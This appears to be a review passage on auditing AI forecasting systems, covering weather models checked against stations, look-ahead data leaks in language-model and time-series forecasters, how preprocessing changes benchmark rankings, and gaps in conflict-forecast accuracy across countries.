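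*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that a revised AIFS outperformed the IFS, ECMWF's physical model, in forecasting daily rainfall at stations in 2023. It did so at all lead times in both hemispheres and the tropics, according to a score that adjusts for the local climate. However, it predicted more than 10 mm of rain too rarely. A good overall score can hide errors in forecasting the heavy rain that causes floods.

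### Gaps in the station checks

When a weather model learns from station readings, testing it at the same stations partly measures how well it has learned their peculiarities. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) therefore tests Google's model at stations kept out of training. For rain, it uses a satellite product, a radar product and rain gauges, because these sources often disagree.

Withholding stations from training does not solve uneven coverage, which *WeatherNext 3* acknowledges. An auditor should therefore report separate scores for rich and poor countries and the number of stations behind each score. A withheld station surrounded by stations used in training is also an easier test than a place with no stations nearby.

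Errors in ERA5 can affect even an audit that checks forecasts against weather stations. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) scored rainfall forecasts against US station data but used ERA5 to set the threshold for extreme rain at each station, because some stations lacked long records. If ERA5 underestimates heavy rain somewhere, the threshold there will be too low, and the audit will count less severe events as extreme.

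Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, reports that Ciira wa Maina's team ran GraphCast and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 weather observatories across Africa, with a "sobering outcome". An auditor would also have to score the IFS at the same stations to find out whether African countries gain from AI forecasts, because a model can have large errors and still be better than the one it replaces.

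Guidance for developers now includes regional checks, but does not require them. *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), written for ECMWF as part of an EU programme, states that developers "must" compare AI models with real-world data, physical models and reanalyses, and "should" test different regions and subgroups. If a group gets worse forecasts, developers "should" analyse and document the difference, and "could" try to reduce it.

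## Pretrained models as forecasters: leaks from the future

Developers train a pretrained model once on a huge collection of text or numbers, and other people then use it for many kinds of forecast. Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers usually test these models on past events. The outcomes of those events may already be in the model's training data or on a web page the model finds. Several audits have measured these look-ahead leaks, but researchers have done much less to check whether the forecasts are equally good for different countries.

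### How pretrained models forecast

A language model reads a question, such as whether a company's share price will reach $190 by December, and answers with a probability. Many systems also let it search for news. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one such system, developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten runs of a language model search independently and each give a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements, searches again and can revise the average. Because language models tend to hedge, a final formula moves the probability p away from 50 percent:

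adjusted p = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

With a = √3, the value the system uses, a forecast of 60 percent becomes 67 percent.

Researchers score such forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On 498 questions from the public test ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.1110. The difference could be due to chance. Nearly all these tests used past events, so the comparison is fair only if the searches did not reveal the answers.

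Time-series foundation models work with numbers instead of text. They learn patterns from many series, such as electricity use, traffic and share prices, and can then extend a new series without further training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, point out that a fair test of either kind of model needs two cutoff dates, one for the input and one for the training data. For example, a model might forecast share returns for January 2010 from returns up to December 2009. The input contains nothing from the future, but if the training data run to 2015, the model has already learned from data later than the forecast date.

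### Searching the past with today's internet

Researchers often try to prevent leaks by limiting search results to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They fetched about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter, and a language model rated how much each page revealed about the answer. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the question opened. For 41 percent, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent.

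Later information leaks in mainly because pages change after publication. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an answer. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there was no war by 2024.

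The order of the results can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025)) 

gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East ranked high, although the date became widely associated with it only in 2023. Deleting pages that contain later facts would not solve this problem.

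To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and tested it on 93 questions from 2025, after its training data ends. The model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer. The researchers had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the result shows how much leaks can affect a score but doesn't measure how much they inflate scores in a typical test.

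### A hand check of 502 searches

Alur and colleagues found similar leaks in their own system. They asked a search service about the share price of the company Tapestry, with the search cut off at July 21, 2024. The reply included the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. They built an automated judge, a language model that checks search results and the forecaster's reasoning for signs of information from after the cutoff. To test the judge, they checked 502 search traces by hand.

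| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| No leak | 65 | 412 | 477 |

Only a fifth of the flags were correct, and the judge missed nine of the 25 leaks. Alur and colleagues applied these rates to 4,411 responses, of which the judge had flagged 236. They estimated that 47 of the flags were real leaks and that the judge had missed another 26, for a leak rate of 1.65 percent.

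This estimate is probably too low. The judge flagged 16 percent of the hand-checked traces but only 5 percent of the larger set, so the sample seems to have too many flagged traces, making the judge look better at finding leaks than it is. Among the 421 unflagged traces in the sample, 2.1 percent were leaks. If the same share of the 4,175 unflagged responses leaked, the judge missed about 89 leaks rather than 26, and the overall leak rate was about 3.1 percent.

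The researchers then re-scored the forecasts, using a simpler version of the system with a Brier score of 0.1159. Removing everything the judge had flagged raised the score to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50 percent on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. These changes are tiny, but both checks rely on the judge's flags, so the leaks it missed still affect the score.

Better evidence comes from questions that nobody could yet answer. In August 2025, the team ran the system on open prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002, compared with 0.1111 for the market prices. The sample is too small to show that the system beat the market, but a leak cannot explain its good score.

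Leaks can also change which model looks best. On a harder set of questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, well ahead of the next-best model's 0.1195 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues call this result a mirage, because 17 percent of gpt-oss-120b's news queries had leaked, affecting 57 percent of the test.

A low leak rate per search result can still affect many questions. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing language-model forecasters, found 137 leaks in 10,000 search results that had passed its filter, or 1.37 percent. If a forecaster reads 30 results per question and leaks occur independently, about a third of questions will have at least one. The count is more reliable than the AIA estimate, because human reviewers confirmed all 137 leaks and found none among 1,000 of the other results.

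### Testing whether a model has seen the data

Auditors of time-series models face a different problem. Developers often document their training data poorly, and the same series can appear under another name or scale. For example, one public dataset of electricity demand is a subset of another with the values divided by 1,000. A very accurate forecast does not prove that a model saw the data in training, since any model can easily forecast a smooth seasonal series.

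Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead examine how a model adapts. The auditor trains it briefly on the suspect dataset and calculates

adaptation efficiency = relative fall in error / distance the model's weights moved

If a model has already been trained on a dataset, training it on that data again should reduce its error quickly with little change to its weights. Because easy data can have the same effect, the auditor repeats the test with four reference models that have never been trained on time series. Suppose the error falls by 40 percent in both the suspect model and a reference model, but the weights move by 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Dividing the error reduction by the weight change gives efficiencies of 2 and 0.5, and this fourfold difference suggests that the suspect model was trained on the data. A logistic regression combines such comparisons into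 a risk score. The auditor sets the threshold high enough to avoid flagging any dataset in a validation set that is known to be clean.

The researchers tested six models on 137 datasets, using the developers' documentation to label each dataset as seen or unseen. The best version of the method had a balanced accuracy of 0.603. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of seen and unseen datasets classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. Using the model's initial error alone scored 0.528. Both figures are uncertain because the labels may be wrong where the documentation is incomplete.

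TSFMAudit cleared 97 percent of the model and dataset pairs in a further test on 50 datasets that other researchers had assembled after the models' release. This shows that it produces few false positives, but a method that never flagged anything would have scored 100 percent. If TSFMAudit also cleared 97 percent of the unseen datasets in the main test, its balanced accuracy of 0.603 would mean that it caught only about 24 percent of the seen ones. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a test is clean.

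### Training on the future can make forecasts worse

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of training a model on data from after the forecast date. They used five kinds of small financial model. Other researchers had trained a separate version of each kind for every year, using data up to the end of that year. The models forecast stock market returns in the United States and 13 other countries over one to 12 months. For each forecast, Chen and colleagues kept the input the same and replaced the version trained only on data from before the forecast date with versions trained on one to three more years of data.

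Among models trained on US share returns, the later versions had larger squared errors for the US market in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast length. The median increase was 5.9 percent of the error from always predicting the historical average. An extra year of training data from before the forecast date had reduced the error by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the same scale. The next year of data, which went past the forecast date, raised it by 5.7 points.

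Simple algebra shows how a model can know more and forecast worse. Let s be the outcome minus the properly dated forecast, and r the change that the later version makes to that forecast. Then

reduction in mean squared error = 2 × average of (s × r) − average of r²

If the forecast is 1 percent and the return is 2 percent, s is 1. Raising the forecast by half a percentage point reduces the squared error by 0.75, but raising it by three points increases the squared error by 3. The later versions changed the forecasts substantially, but the changes matched the original errors too weakly to reduce the squared error. The formula does not explain why the match was so weak.

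The result also depends on the training data. When the models were trained on shares from around the world, the later versions had a median advantage of 1.4 points for the US market. Because each version was trained separately from scratch, the comparison reflects every difference between two models, not only the added years of data.

Other researchers have found that language models do benefit from such leaks. In *DatedGPT* (2026), models that had trained past the date of a news headline gave signals that predicted share returns better than those of properly dated models. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how strongly a model recalls what happened to a particular company on a particular date. Llama-3.3-70B's recall fell sharply for events after December 2023, when its training data ended, and the sign of a leak disappeared from its forecasts. Language models may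 differ from numerical models here because text often states outcomes directly, whereas a numerical model has to learn them from price patterns. An auditor who finds a leak therefore has to measure its effect, though even a leak that lowers the score invalidates the test.

### Preprocessing can change the ranking

A comparison of models can mislead even without a leak. Before forecasting, researchers often transform a series, for example by scaling it or by differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Some models do something similar internally. In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) argue that tests which only scale the data favour those models. They ran 11 models with 16 combinations of transformations on about 29,000 series from a forecasting competition.

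The table shows the average rank of five models, where 1 would mean that a model was the best of the 11 on every series.

| Model | Scaling only | Differencing only | Best combination for each series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS (classical statistics) | 4.51 | 5.25 | 6.70 |
| Chronos2-Synth (pretrained) | 4.85 | 4.68 | 6.34 |
| Linear regression | 5.61 | 5.23 | 6.87 |
| MLP (simple neural network) | 7.58 | 6.17 | 4.88 |
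| Informer (neural network) | 8.18 | 6.17 | 5.23 |

With scaling only, ETS ranked first and Informer last. When each model had the best combination for each series, the MLP ranked first, Informer second and ETS ninth.

The last column needs caution, because the researchers chose the best combination after seeing the forecast errors. No forecaster has those errors in advance, so the choice is a kind of look-ahead leak. Choosing this way may also favour erratic models, which have more to gain from the best of 16 attempts. The first two columns are a fairer comparison, since each applies one rule to every series. The order changed there too, with linear regression moving from fifth to second.

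### Conflict forecasts in 22 countries

Few studies have directly audited language-model forecasts by country. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o could forecast rising violence in 22 countries. Given only a country and a 30-day period, the models had to predict whether deaths in armed conflict would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel.

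The audit reports F1 scores, which combine the share of escalations that a model forecast with the share of its warnings that were correct. Llama scored 0.403 in the least-covered countries and 0.100 in the most-covered ones, so at first sight it served neglected countries better. But F1 depends on how common escalation is. If a share q of periods have an escalation, a forecaster who always says yes scores

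F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

Escalations occurred in 25 percent of cases in the least-covered countries and 4 percent in the most-covered ones, so always predicting escalation would score 0.403 in the first group and 0.080 in the second. Llama scored 0.403 in the least-covered countries because it predicted escalation in all 210 cases there.

A fairer measure is the share of escalations the model predicted minus the share of quiet periods in which it predicted escalation. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The table applies this measure to Nemkova's results and includes a logistic regression that used recent deaths and events, but not the country, as inputs.

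| Forecaster | Least covered (7 countries) | Middle (11) | Most covered (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | −0.12 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.85 |

Both language models did worse in the least-covered countries than in the middle group, but they had little skill anywhere. Llama also predicted escalation in every period for Israel, the country with the most coverage, so a lack of news cannot be the only reason for its blanket forecasts. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the four most-covered countries and missed all five that occurred there. Five events are too few to support firm conclusions about that group.

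The regression also did worst in the least-covered countries, which suggests that violence there is harder to predict or less well recorded. Nemkova notes that the conflict database misses more events where there are fewer journalists. As in District B, poor records can affect both the forecast and the test.

Nemkova attributes the language models' failure to fixed ideas about countries that override evidence of change, but in the main test the models received no recent evidence. In a second test, they received event counts for three earlier months. Their F1 scores in the least-covered countries fell, but by the fairer measure Llama's result there rose from 0.00 to 0.08 and GPT-4o's from −0.12 to −0.07, though both models got worse in the middle group. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones with access to news might do much better.

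### Indirect evidence on regions and languages

No published audit appears to compare language-model forecasts of the same events across languages, or to count the questions in the main forecasting sets by region. Researchers have instead broken down results by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly with a question's topic and wording, and that adding news improved forecasts in some areas and worsened them in others.

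Counting a forecasting test's questions by region would be simple. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) did this for a test of factual knowledge and found that 8.4 percent of the 4,326 questions referred to the Global South. More than a third of those were about Colombia. If a forecasting test had a similar mix, its average score would be a poor measure of forecast quality for Africa or South Asia.

Studies of related tasks give reason to expect less accurate forecasts for poorer regions and in languages other than English. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models estimating opinion survey results made larger errors for poorer countries and those with less internet access. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) found that models were worse at reconstructing travel routes in most of the Global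 South, and cites Manvi and colleagues (2024), who found a bias towards wealthier regions. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models lost accuracy outside English, but their confidence fell only about half as much. Forecasts with the same fault would be overconfident as well as less accurate.

As with weather forecasts, a comparison of accuracy across regions must allow for how predictable the events are. If 5 percent of the events asked about in one region happen, always forecasting 5 percent gives a Brier score of 0.048. If half happen in another region, always forecasting 50 percent gives 0.25. A model that scores 0.06 in the first region and 0.15 in the second is worse than this simple rule in the first and much better in the second. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by type of event rather than by region, using 3,000 questions from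 the prediction market Polymarket.

Leaks could also distort a regional comparison. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well language models recall past events, found that they recall more about countries with larger economies. A forecasting test on past events may therefore inflate scores most for those countries and show a gap that would not exist for future events. Asking about future events avoids this problem, but the auditor must wait for enough outcomes in every region.
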